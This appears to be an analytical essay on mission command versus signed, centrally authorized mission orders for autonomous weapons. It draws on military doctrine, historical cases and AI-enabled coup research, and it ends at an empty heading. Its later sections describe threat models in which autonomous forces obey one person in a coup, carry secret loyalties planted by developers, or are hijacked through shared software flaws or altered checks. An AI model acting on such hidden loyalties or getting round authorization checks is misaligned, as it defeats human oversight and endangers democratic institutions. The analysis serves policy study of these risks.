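# Mission command and the central authorization of autonomous forces

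## What are mission command and central authorization?

Mission command is a way of commanding armed forces in which superiors set the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates choose the method. NATO has made it a tenet of its doctrine. Central authorization is a requirement that forces act only with permission from a designated higher authority. It is familiar from nuclear weapons, and some people now propose it for autonomous forces, which would obey only orders with valid cryptographic signatures.

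Mission command and central authorization lead to different actions when communications fail. Suppose a battalion sends a company to seize a bridge by dawn, so that enemy reinforcements cannot cross a river. The company's captain arrives to find the bridge down and enemy trucks driving through a ford two kilometres upstream. The battalion's radio is dead. The captain attacks at the ford, as an officer should under mission command, because the purpose of taking the bridge was to keep the enemy from crossing. If the battalion had instead sent armed drones with a signed order permitting attacks within one kilometre of the bridge, they would detect the trucks but hold their fire, as designed, because the ford is outside the permitted area and no new order can reach them. The trucks would get across.

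### Mission command in current doctrine

The U.S. Army's main manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), defines mission command as the Army's style of command and control, in which subordinates have the power to make decisions and carry them out locally, to the degree that suits the situation. Mission command is therefore not an alternative to command and control, which is the general term for a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces. Before 2019 the Army also used the phrase "mission command" for a staff function and the supporting equipment, and found that this caused confusion. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* describes mission command more briefly as "centralized intent and decentralized execution".

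Both definitions rest on the view that war is too uncertain for detailed direction from above. According to the U.S. Army, no one person knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with them all. Subordinates near the fighting often understand the situation better than their headquarters does. The Army also tells commanders to assume that the enemy or the terrain will interrupt their communications, and to write orders that still work when this happens.

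The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commanders delegate more authority to subordinates whose competence and judgment they have seen, and subordinates act more readily when they trust their commander to stand behind the result. Shared understanding is a common picture of the situation and the operation's purpose, which grows out of common schooling, doctrine and training. Mission orders state the results to attain and leave the means to the recipient. Accepting risk means acting without perfect intelligence, because waiting carries risks too.

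Disciplined initiative is the principle that matters most for the captain at the ford. The Army defines it as a duty to use initiative, within the constraints of the commander's intent, to achieve the desired end state. Subordinates follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation, because the enemy has done something unforeseen or a better opportunity has appeared. They then consider whether a different action would further the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. If there is time, they report and recommend a course of action. If they cannot reach their commander, or the chance would pass while they tried, they "must depart from their orders". If they are unsure whether to call or act, the Army wants them to act if the action fits the intent. After acting, they report when they can.

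The British Army describes the same thing as an obligation. In the foreword to the Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991*, a 2024 collection of first-hand accounts, Major General Zac Stenning names responsibility, unity of command, freedom of action, trust and mutual understanding as founding principles. He adds "the responsibility to act to achieve the superior commander's intent". An officer who waited at the ruined bridge for the radio to come back would have failed in that responsibility.

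Subordinates under mission command still work within limits. In the U.S. Army, commanders judge how much control each task needs. Landing troops by helicopter requires close synchronization and tight control, while pursuing a retreating enemy leaves many more decisions to the people doing it. Commanders may tighten control when subordinates are poorly trained, trust is low, or the situation is legally or ethically ambiguous. They also reserve some decisions for themselves.

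### The parts of an order

American and other NATO forces write most orders in five paragraphs: the situation, the mission, the execution, logistics, and command and signals. The execution paragraph contains the commander's intent and most of the limits. The extracts below come from an invented order for the company at the bridge.

| Part | Sample wording | Purpose or limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | B Company seizes the north bridge by 0600 in order to stop enemy reinforcements crossing the river. | A task, a deadline and a purpose |
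| Intent: purpose | Let the battalion clear the town without interference from outside. | Purpose |
| Intent: key tasks | Control the river crossings. Keep the south road open. | Mainly purpose |
| Intent: end state | The battalion holds the town, no enemy unit remains south of the river, and residents can use the south road. | Purpose |
| Control measures | Stay between the railway and the canal. Do not cross the river. No artillery fire on the town after 0500 without battalion approval. | Limit |
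| Rules of engagement | Fire only on identified enemy fighters or in self-defence. Do not fire on the waterworks without brigade approval. | Limit |

The U.S. Army considers an intent longer than a brief paragraph probably too long, and wants soldiers two levels down to remember it without looking at the order. The intent's statement of purpose goes beyond the "in order to" clause of the mission statement and connects the unit's work with the larger operation. Key tasks are activities that the force as a whole must perform, and the Army does not assign them to any one unit. This helps the captain, because the key task "control the river crossings" covers holding the ford even though nobody told B Company to hold it.

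Services differ over the middle element of intent. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Introduction to the Operations Order*, a training handout for officer candidates, breaks intent into purpose, method and end state. In its worked example, the method is to send out squad-sized patrols, and the end state is an enemy "unable to interfere with company operations", with friendly forces free to move throughout the area. Many actions could produce that end state, though the method narrows the choice among them somewhat.

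Control measures are the concrete limits in an order, such as boundaries, timings and fire restrictions. The U.S. Army regards the boundary as the most important, because it marks the ground where a commander may operate freely unless the order adds constraints. Boundaries also keep neighbouring units out of each other's way, and some fire restrictions are meant to stop them from shooting at each other. A captain who crossed the railway in pursuit of the trucks might run into another company's fire.

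Rules of engagement are standing directives on when, where and against whom force may be used. An order outline for Army officer cadets at Southern University in Louisiana lists them under coordinating instructions, near the fire control measures, but they may come from far above the unit. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, authorizes them. Commanders at any level may send a request for a change up the chain with their reasons, but the Council keeps the power to grant it. The rules do not limit the right of self-defence. NATO teaches mission command but already reserves this important kind of permission to its highest political body.

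Purpose and limit overlap more than the table suggests. The U.S. Army holds that the intent itself "establishes the limits within which a subordinate may exercise initiative", and it counts the intent among the control measures that a commander may not delegate. This makes sense for a trained officer, because an action that does nothing for the end state falls outside the intent. But checking a limit set by the intent is very different from checking a geographic limit. Anyone who has a map and knows the company's position can tell whether it has crossed the railway. Somebody deciding whether an attack at the ford serves the purpose of the operation has to judge what the enemy is trying to do, what the battalion needs, and what the company would have to give up.

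### Autonomous weapons and signed orders

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects is autonomous, but a drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control is not, even if its electronics are advanced.

In human forces, central authorization consists of rules. Under NATO doctrine, commanders can never delegate more authority than they received, and the issuer can always change the conditions. A soldier can still break such a rule because a rifle does not check for permission, so the armed forces rely on training beforehand and punishment afterwards. The builders of an autonomous weapon can write software that checks for a valid permission before the weapon acts and blocks the action without one. That permission would come from a signed mission order,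 a machine-readable order that a system obeys only if the order's cryptographic signatures are valid.

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign an order, the signer's computer combines the private key with the exact text to produce the signature, a string of digits sent with the order. The weapon uses its copy of the public key to check whether the signature matches the text. If anyone has altered a single character, say to move a boundary or extend a deadline, the check fails. In practice, no one can work out the private key from the public one, so an enemy who captures a drone and reads its public key still cannot sign orders.

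A successful check thus shows that the text is unchanged and that someone with the private key signed it. That person may have stolen the key or been forced to use it, and the order may be unlawful or unwise. The check also gives no protection if someone can replace the software that performs it. Armed forces could require signatures from several people, so that one stolen key or one disloyal officer would not be enough to authorize an order, but each signature would still have the same limits.

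Central authorization departs most from mission command when superiors don't respond. The U.S. Army encourages subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander refuses. A force under central authorization may not act without a reply, at least on anything its current order does not already cover.

### Where a gate can stand

Proposals for human control of autonomous weapons often differ over when someone must give approval. Approval can be required at three main points.

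Central authorization can take place before a system is fielded. Officials review a drone model's design and test results and decide whether the armed forces may have it. US policy on autonomous weapons already requires a senior review at this stage for some systems. This kind of authorization can keep an unreliable weapon out of the arsenal, but it doesn't control how commanders later use a weapon that was approved.

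A mission-level checkpoint comes later and recurs. The force has to pass it before a mission starts or changes, but not before each shot. In the example, designated people would sign an order that names the drone group, the area around the bridge, the permitted targets and an expiry time. Within those terms, the drones could attack one truck after another without further authorization. To go to the ford, they would need a new order, or an earlier one with wider terms.

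Engagement-level approval requires a human decision before each use of force. An operator would look at each truck, or each group of trucks, and permit or forbid the strike. This gives the closest control over targets but depends most heavily on communications. If the radio failed, drones under this rule could not fire even at the bridge, where a mission-level order would have let them continue.

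The gates address different concerns, and a force could use all of them at once. A drone model might pass its review, receive a signed order for the night, and still need an operator's consent for any target near a hospital. Signed mission orders are the middle option. They seem more compatible with mission command than approval of every shot because they leave the machines some freedom of action after launch, but they don't give the machines the captain's freedom to go beyond the order.

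Would armed forces that train their officers to act without permission accept a checkpoint that stops a force that lacks permission? And how much does a signed order constrain an autonomous force if the order states only a broad intent? Commanders would find broad orders far easier to accept, but such orders would constrain the force less. An order authorizing the drones to "stop enemy reinforcements crossing the river" would have let them attack at the ford. But the same order, validly signed, might also have covered attacks on a ferry full of civilians, or on a town ten kilometres away where the reinforcements were assembling.

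## What does initiative gain in war, and what does central control cost?

A captain who attacks at a ford on their own initiative disrupts the battalion's plan, perhaps badly. Under mission command, armies accept this risk because they expect officers in that position to usually do more good than harm, since they can see the ground and act at once. Modern armies based this expectation largely on Prussian and German experience.

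### From Prussia to the modern armies

Shamir (2011), in *Transforming Command*, traces mission command to the reforms that rebuilt the Prussian army in the thirteen years after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the Prussian General Staff for three decades from the late 1850s, made it normal practice. His armies had grown too large and too spread out for one man to direct with the communications of the day. Field, in *Review Essay*, an Australian Army review of Shamir's book, cites his judgment that the realities of the era forced this style of command on Moltke. But according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, the idea goes back to the seventeenth century, and Moltke first set it out as a system in 1858.

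Other Western armies mostly ignored mission command until the second half of the Cold War, when they wanted a way to offset the Red Army's numbers. American and British officers studied the Wehrmacht, the German armed forces of the Nazi period, and concluded that mission command had given it an edge. The armies that took it up had also been shaken by recent wars, which Field lists: defeat in Vietnam for the Americans, a hard-won victory in the Falklands for the British, and poor performances in 1973 and later in Lebanon for the Israelis. All three adopted mission command as part of manoeuvre warfare, a doctrine that aims to unbalance an enemy with speed and surprise instead of wearing him down.

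Shamir argues that mission command changed twice as the three armies adopted it from the Germans. Each army first interpreted it through its own habits when writing doctrine, and then its training, personnel policies and relations with civilian leaders changed it again in the field. The three armies have had mixed success with mission command, so even if it explains German victories, an army that copies the German vocabulary may not get the same results.

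### The argument for initiative and its most famous test

Two critics of mission command, a professor at the U.S. Army War College and an Army colonel, give a good statement of the reasoning behind it. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) reconstructs the argument from three premises. The enemy adapts, so no plan survives intact. Each side tries to make good decisions faster than the other. War is confusing, and more knowledge of the situation is lost at each step up the hierarchy.

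Suppose the captain and the battalion commander are equally able. If both decide immediately, the captain has better information, and if the commander first collects the same information, the captain decides sooner. The captain therefore has the advantage unless the decision depends on something only the battalion knows, such as where its other companies are about to move.

Commanders who delegate decisions give their subordinates more initiative but have to accept more uncertainty about what their force will do. Commanders who keep those decisions become more certain themselves but leave the people below them less certain. Martin van Creveld, an Israeli military historian, described this trade-off in *Command in War* (1985), which *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2024) summarizes. He argued that neither arrangement removes the uncertainty. The argument for mission command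 adds that people at the bottom are better placed to deal with it.

Van Creveld's earlier book *Fighting Power* (1982), on the German and American armies of the Second World War, is the best-known comparison of two armies with different styles. It drew on the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, who analysed several dozen engagements and calculated that German ground troops inflicted casualties on the British and Americans at a rate about 50 per cent higher than they suffered them. Van Creveld credited German organization. In his account, the German army put its best men into fighting units, sent replacements forward in groups that already knew each other, and gave junior leaders wide freedom, while the Americans ran their army more like an industrial firm and sent replacements one at a time to units full of strangers.

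Critics disputed both the numbers and the explanation. John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, objected in 1986 that Dupuy's sample contained too many of Germany's best divisions. Omer Bartov, a historian of the Eastern Front, found that losses there were so heavy that close-knit groups could not have held the army together for long. He put more weight on Nazi indoctrination and on a military justice system that executed well over ten thousand German soldiers. Even if Dupuy's figures are right, *Fighting Power* compares two armies that also differed in recruitment, replacement, discipline and much else, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from letting captains decide.

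### Armies centralized from fear of coups

A better test would compare similar armies under looser and tighter control. Rulers who fear their own officers have come close to creating this comparison through coup-proofing, which means making it harder for the armed forces to overthrow the government. They may promote loyalists, split the army into rival forces, or move commanders before they can win a following.

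Caitlin Talmadge, an American political scientist, studied the effects in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), and then in a book, *The Dictator's Army* (2015). The thesis compares North with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq during their war of 1980 to 1988. Talmadge chose these pairs because the opponents were fairly evenly matched in wealth, population, type of regime and other factors that usually explain military performance. The thesis tests whether performance depended on how political leaders handled promotions, training, command arrangements and the flow of information. At one extreme, leaders promote on merit, train hard, let field commanders decide and encourage officers to share what they know, and at the other they do the reverse.

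Talmadge judged each army by whether it could keep units together under fire, carry out basic tactics, and conduct complex operations such as combined attacks by tanks, infantry and artillery, rather than by whether it won. Because Talmadge counts initiative among the things that complex operations require, decentralized armies did better at them partly by definition. The first two measures do not have this problem. South Vietnam generally did badly on all three measures, despite enormous American aid. Its 1st Division, where political leaders interfered in less damaging ways, fought about as well as the North Vietnamese.

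Iraq gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. Iraqi officers carried out seven coups between 1936 and 1941 and several more by 1968, when one of them brought Saddam Hussein's party to power. One of Saddam's generals recalled him saying that "the army is like a pet tiger". Saddam promoted relatives and party members, and kept most officers from training abroad. The Republican Guard, originally a palace guard, reported directly to him, as did a party militia of 250,000 men. Commanders at the front were often afraid to attack or withdraw without specific permission. They passed decisions up the chain of command to Saddam and a small staff in Baghdad, who had neither the communications nor the expertise to handle them.

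Officers also shared less information. They concealed their losses because they feared execution, so they did not get reinforcements. They avoided talking to one another in case someone accused them of plotting. Senior officers later said that they often got news sooner from the media than from their own commanders at the front.

By 1986, after years of stalemate, Saddam had come to see Iran as the greater danger. In meetings that July and the following March, his generals persuaded him to let an expanded Republican Guard mount offensives. He withdrew many of the political officers, stopped the constant rotation of commanders, and gave professionals more control over how battles were fought. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to about 25, and practised attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions. It then won a quick series of battles that ended the war in 1988. After the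 war, Saddam removed much of the Guard's senior leadership. Talmadge (2013) notes in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* that the Iraqi army was ineffective again in 1991 and 2003.

The Iraqi recovery is strong evidence that Saddam's earlier system had crippled his army, but weaker evidence for the value of initiative. Better officers, more training, new equipment and looser command all came at about the same time, and Iraq also used chemical weapons in the 1988 offensives. Kenneth Pollack, another scholar of Arab armies, acknowledges that Iraqi generals began trying to make junior commanders more aggressive and quicker to react, but he stresses that the Guard rehearsed its operations from detailed scripts. The Guard's victories may therefore owe more to competent central planning than to captains who departed from their orders.

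Saddam kept political control and remained closely involved in military affairs throughout, but he changed what he used his power for. Talmadge makes a similar observation about Germany, whose army had great autonomy in the First World War and very little under Hitler, yet fought well at the tactical and operational levels in both periods. Apparently, a ruler can keep firm control of the army as an institution without ruining its ability to fight, as long as he does not try to run its battles.

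Statistical studies cover more wars in less detail. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011), Pilster and Böhmelt argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership, their initiative and the coordination of different units. They tested this on pairs of attackers and defenders and, as Sudduth explains in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (2016), measured how many attackers were killed for each defender killed. The more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each defender killed.

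In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) used a new dataset and found that states which coup-proofed, or whose armies had a large role in internal security, were substantially less likely to win wars against other states. The result held after they accounted for material strength and regime type. They also tried to improve on earlier work, which often used recent coups as a sign of bad relations between rulers and officers. By that measure, the United States and Iraq looked the same in 1991, because neither had had a recent coup.

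Both statistical results agree with the Iraqi case, but neither isolates the effect of requiring permission. Pilster and Böhmelt's evidence concerns counterbalancing, the practice of dividing soldiers among rival organizations. Whether or not an army is divided this way, it can let its captains decide for themselves or make them ask first. Casualty ratios are also hard to interpret, as Talmadge points out in her thesis, because an army may lose few men because it fought well, surrendered or ran away.

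### When initiative goes wrong

Japan's Kwantung Army shows what can happen when officers act on their own idea of the national interest. In 1931 it guarded the Japanese-controlled South Manchuria Railway and a leased territory on the coast. Two of its staff officers, Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, wanted Japan to take all of Manchuria but had no authority from Tokyo to do it. On the night of 18 September their accomplices set off a small explosion on the railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, and blamed Chinese saboteurs. The blast did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. Japanese troops attacked the nearby Chinese garrison anyway, and the army's commander, General Honjō Shigeru, approved once the fighting had started.

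The cabinet in Tokyo decided to keep the conflict from spreading. Three days after the explosion, the commander of Japan's forces in Korea sent troops across the border to help, without the imperial approval he needed. The cabinet then agreed to pay for them. Within about five months Japanese forces held most of Manchuria, and in March 1932 their local clients proclaimed the puppet state of Manchukuo. Itagaki and Ishiwara both later became generals.

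Mission command does not permit any of this, because officers must serve their superiors' intent and these two replaced it with their own. But like officers using legitimate initiative, they saw an opportunity, acted before anyone could refuse, and left their superiors to deal with the result. An army that praises such initiative when it succeeds may find it hard to punish officers who abuse it, especially after they have won.

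A rule requiring Tokyo's signature would have stopped the plotters if the signed order had named particular places and actions. But the Kwantung Army had a standing duty to protect the railway, and the plotters staged an attack on the railway so that their offensive would look like part of that duty. An order that said only "protect the railway" might have covered at least the first night's fighting.

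Initiative can also fail even when commanders are loyal. Kikuchi recounts how the U.S. Army centralized its air power after its defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943. Each air unit had answered to the ground commander it supported, and critics at the time blamed this for the poor use of aircraft overall. A ground commander can sensibly keep aircraft overhead while another part of the front needs them far more. By July, Army doctrine put air power under central command.

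Hill and Niemi argue more broadly against treating decentralization as the default. They point to the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, infantry formations that would have fallen apart if the men in the ranks had made independent decisions. Speed is not always an advantage either. Fabius saved Rome from Hannibal by avoiding decisive battles, and Custer's quick decisions at the Little Bighorn led to disaster. Their most persuasive argument is that good judgment is rare. Modern sensors can give almost everyone the facts, but few people understand what they mean, and the person who understands best may be a staff officer far from the fighting. The ancient examples are less convincing, because a soldier in a phalanx had far less to decide than the captain of a detached company.

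Under a proposal called "flexive command", commanders would decide case by case where control should lie. They would ask how fast the decisions come, how complex the problems are, how well people can communicate, and what failure would mean politically. Strategic risk and technically difficult problems favour central control, while poor communications, fast decisions and many simultaneous operations favour delegation. During the Cuban missile crisis, no ship's captain could expect to act freely, because a mistake might have started a nuclear war. In Normandy, a local commander let a soldier try fitting tanks with steel prongs to break through hedgerows, and the idea then spread across the army.

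An obvious difficulty with flexive command is that its questions can have opposite answers. At the ford, the dead radio and the moving trucks are reasons to let the captain decide, but if the far bank belonged to a neutral country, the political risk would be a reason to leave the decision to the battalion or someone well above it. Hill and Niemi offer no way to weigh these reasons against each other, and they admit that the concept provides few firm prescriptions. They expect meaningful control of autonomous weapons to move to higher levels, because a junior officer would have little chance to intervene usefully when a group of robots coordinates at machine speed.

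### Preaching initiative and practising control

Armed forces that teach mission command often fail to follow it, and better communications have increased the temptation for commanders to interfere. Kikuchi, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces this problem in the U.S. Air Force, whose formula after the Gulf War was "centralized control and decentralized execution". One air commander allocated aircraft across a theatre and left pilots and other front-line leaders to carry out the missions. By the 1995 bombing campaign in Bosnia, networks were good enough for the air commander to direct individual aircraft.

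Papers by military students, summarized in a U.S. Army collection, describe how central control can discourage initiative. Major Salvatore Corrado's *Communicating in a Degraded Environment* (2025) argues that senior leaders with live battlefield data struggle not to intervene when a junior commander departs slightly from what they expect. The junior commander learns that initiative brings intervention and gradually stops using it. Captain Esther Yoon's *JADC2 Will Not Win the Conflict* (2021) argues that linking every platform to one operations centre spreads responsibility across a large staff, which makes individuals unwilling to take risks. These effects are plausible, but the summaries do not measure how often they occur.

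The Air Force has tried to move away from centralized control because its air operations centres are fixed sites within range of Chinese missiles, and one strike or a cut link could leave aircraft across a theatre without direction. In 2021 it formally adopted mission command and replaced "centralized control" with "distributed control", so that subordinate commanders could plan and coordinate if they lost contact with the centre. It also plans to spread small groups of aircraft across many bases. Since 2013 its Pacific command has practised sending four F-22 fighters and a transport plane to a new base and having the fighters ready to fly within 24 hours.

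Kikuchi finds that the same reforms also increase the need for central control. A bomber flying from the United States to the Middle East needs a tanker from one command and a radar aircraft from another. The new Air Force and Navy concepts depend on even closer timing, with widely separated units combining their fire on the same enemy. Such operations are difficult to coordinate without a centre. Kikuchi suggests that units may learn to coordinate directly with each other under a shared intent, but this would extend mission command beyond what its Prussian inventors needed.

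### What a gate before the mission would cost

None of these studies tested a signature requirement, and all of them examined human forces, so the findings on coup-proofing transfer only in part. Much of Iraq's trouble came from incompetent officers, poor training and fear of reporting bad news, none of which would be caused by a cryptographic check on a group of drones. The delay from referring decisions upwards does transfer. However, Iraqi commanders had to refer decisions in the middle of battle, while a mission-level checkpoint would usually cause the delay before the fighting started. The evidence does not support predicting that such a checkpoint would do as much harm as Saddam's early system.

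The closest working precedent for central authorization may be the air tasking order, the detailed document an air operations centre uses to assign aircraft to missions and targets. A central authority issues it before the flight, much as it would a signed mission order. American air forces have fought several wars this way, but against opponents who could not seriously attack their headquarters or networks. The Air Force's change of doctrine suggests that it expects this method to work much less well against China. An authorization gate would probably hinder a planned strike on a fixed target only a little, but greatly hinder a pursuit, where the enemy keeps moving out of the area the order covers.

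Corrado's account of micromanagement suggests another drawback of central control, though it would depend on how the people who hold the keys behave. A headquarters that watches live video and must sign every mission could easily start writing narrower orders, with smaller areas and shorter deadlines, and demanding a new signature for each small change. The officers commanding the drones would then be asking permission for almost every strike, even though the software would still be checking only mission orders.

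## Why do some people want autonomous forces gated at the level of the mission?

A gate before the mission makes autonomous forces slower and less flexible, but many of its supporters accept this because they fear a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They worry that a head of state, a general or a company executive could seize power without needing any officers, whereas Saddam Hussein worried about the officers themselves.

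### A coup without supporters

The argument has four premises:

1. Seizing power by force takes people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers and officials, and they can refuse.
2. Autonomous weapons and robots could replace enough soldiers to do the job.
3. These machines might obey one person or a small group.
4. A small part of the armed forces can be enough.

If all four are true, one person could take over a country without persuading anybody else to help.

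The least controversial premise is that a coup depends on people, because a plotter has to seek help from others who may well refuse. According to Davidson and colleagues, established democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

The premise that machines can replace soldiers is the furthest from being true. The authors are writing about AI that outperforms top human experts, and in 2025 they judged that military systems were neither autonomous enough nor common enough for a coup. A drone that can destroy a truck cannot clear a parliament building room by room. Robots also need people to repair and arm them, unless machines do that work too. The authors still expect competition between states to push armed forces to automate.

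They give three reasons why the machines might obey one person. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can openly demand obedience. Designers would find it hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, and many people would not trust it to overrule a general on a point of law. A war scare could also rush weapons into service before anyone had settled the matter. In one of their scenarios, developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first.

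Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. Automating only part of a military could therefore be dangerous. But the remaining human soldiers might resist, so the plotters would have to win quickly or appear to have already won.

The paper also describes other routes to a coup. A developer could build secret loyalties into weapons, a hacker could seize them, or someone could secretly manufacture a private force. Requiring a signed mission order mainly guards against forces that openly obey one person. It would do little against a weapon whose maker had built in a way around the check, and nothing against a private army built without the check.

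The main recommendation for military systems is that nobody should control enough of them to stage a coup. Small groups of weapons could answer to different junior officers, so that a general would need the cooperation of human subordinates to use a large force. Alternatively, a large group could act together but take orders only after several people had approved them. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. This approval process is effectively a mission-level checkpoint. Splitting command among junior officers is closer to mission command, because it keeps people like the captain at the ford in charge of some of the weapons.

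Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train the machines to refuse illegal orders, independent groups to test them, and governments to buy from several suppliers. They suggest a hard-coded remote off-switch that would work even if the AI does not behave as intended. More tentatively, they propose that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any human insurrection.

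### What officers refused in Seoul

South Korea showed how much soldiers' reluctance can matter. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. He sent troops to the National Election Commission and the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand an end to martial law.

Special forces helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross the airspace over Seoul. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts that Kim got no clear answer about the flight's purpose and refused three times, beginning at 22:46. The helicopters reached the National Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have. Enough lawmakers arrived in the meantime to demand the end of martial law at 01:02, and the troops soon withdrew.

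Other officers also obstructed the operation. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. All seven members of a military legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Soldiers who went there anyway stalled, for instance by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). A brigade commander at the Assembly kept his unit's live ammunition in his possession, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025).

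The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It held that the Assembly could vote so promptly only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police", according to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

The most senior commanders behaved much less well. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years in prison for their parts in the insurrection (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). One was Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Army Special Warfare Command. Days after the attempt, he said he had sent troops to parliament but defied an order to drag lawmakers out (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). But the court found that he took the leading role in sending special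 forces to the Assembly and trying to block the vote, according to Choi (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24. It credited the lack of direct violence partly to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

These officers used their initiative to resist an order from the top. The Diplomat connects their conduct with mission command because field commanders received vague directives such as "occupy the National Assembly" and had to decide for themselves what to do. Their conduct fits mission command only loosely, since Yoon's intent was fairly obvious by the time his troops were breaking windows, and the officers served the law instead. Like the plotters of the Kwantung Army, they put their own judgment above their orders, though to prevent an abuse of force rather than to commit one.

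An autonomous force with a valid order from the president would not have stopped for noodles. It might not have needed Colonel Kim either, if computers had handled his approval automatically. A mission-level checkpoint would restore some of that human judgment by relying on the people who sign off on the mission.

### Forethought's policy ideas

Forethought returned to the subject in 2026 with *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals for legislators. The paper cites the Korean refusals and warns that automation could leave nobody to refuse or delay an undemocratic order. It notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the department could rescind the directive at any time.

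The article calls for work on rules that would make these weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. Its examples include multi-party authorization, in which several people must approve an action; a cap on the amount of autonomous force any one human can command; and geofencing, which uses software to limit where a weapon can operate. The article does not work out any of these in detail. A cap, for instance, would need some way of comparing a thousand small drones with ten large ones.

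The paper accepts that such rules could slow the adoption of AI, and it takes this risk seriously: "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." It therefore prefers safeguards that do not significantly erode capability. This makes geofencing attractive, since a limit on operations at home does not weaken forces in a war abroad.

### Accidents and hijacking

People who are not worried about coups may still want a gate to guard against error and enemy interference. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, focused on these risks in an April 2026 paper on human control of lethal AI. One of its examples comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before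 firing. A tactical director later ordered launchers to be made ready, apparently not knowing or forgetting that this would start an engagement automatically, and Patriot destroyed another friendly aircraft.

Modern AI can also fail when conditions change. Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyse imagery, was trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there.

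A mission-level checkpoint would help more with the Maven problem than with the Patriot one. Before signing the order, someone could ask whether the system had ever worked in that terrain. But the Patriot crews were on an authorized mission, so a signature at the start would not have saved the aircraft. The area and expiry time set in an order can only limit how far a malfunction spreads.

The same is true of hijacking. Davidson and colleagues fear that many weapons will share the same software flaws, so that one attacker could disable some and seize others at once. A signature requirement would block false commands, but it would not stop an attacker who had altered the software or an enemy who disguised a target to fool the weapon's image recognition.

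### Why the mission and not the shot?

Engagement-level approval would deal with accidents more directly and keep more people in a position to refuse. One objection is the pace of modern war. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Defense One (2026), or at least one every 86 seconds on average. By 6 April the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), an average of about one every four minutes. Former officials suggested in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the humans behind the AI-supported systems may be unable to keep up.

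However, more than 86 seconds was available to examine each target. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the strikes resulted from months and in some cases years of planning, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. People can also work in parallel, and fifty teams reviewing targets around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each one. Approving every strike at this pace is therefore possible, but it takes a lot of people, and more as the number of weapons grows.

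If planners had grouped the same 1,000 targets into twenty missions, one panel of signers would have had 72 minutes for each mission. The panel would save time by judging only the terms of each order and leaving the fifty targets in each mission to somebody or something else.

ARI prefers to slow down each shot by having Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI reasons that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task was rather different from deciding whether to fire.

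An officer who spent the minimum five seconds on each target would get through 1,000 of them in 83 minutes. ARI calls the figure a floor and says that operators also need training and well-designed displays. But it also argues in its paper that with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless. By that standard, an officer given five seconds would often approve targets without meaningful review.

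Approval of each shot has a worse defect as a way to prevent coups, since a coup may not involve any shots. The soldiers in Seoul did not fire at anyone, and Yoon's plan could have worked if they had just kept lawmakers out of the chamber. Robots could have blocked the doors without ever needing permission to fire. But anyone asked to sign an order sending them to the Assembly would have understood roughly what was going on if they had read it. Colonel Kim became suspicious just from asking what a flight was for.

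### Who holds the keys?

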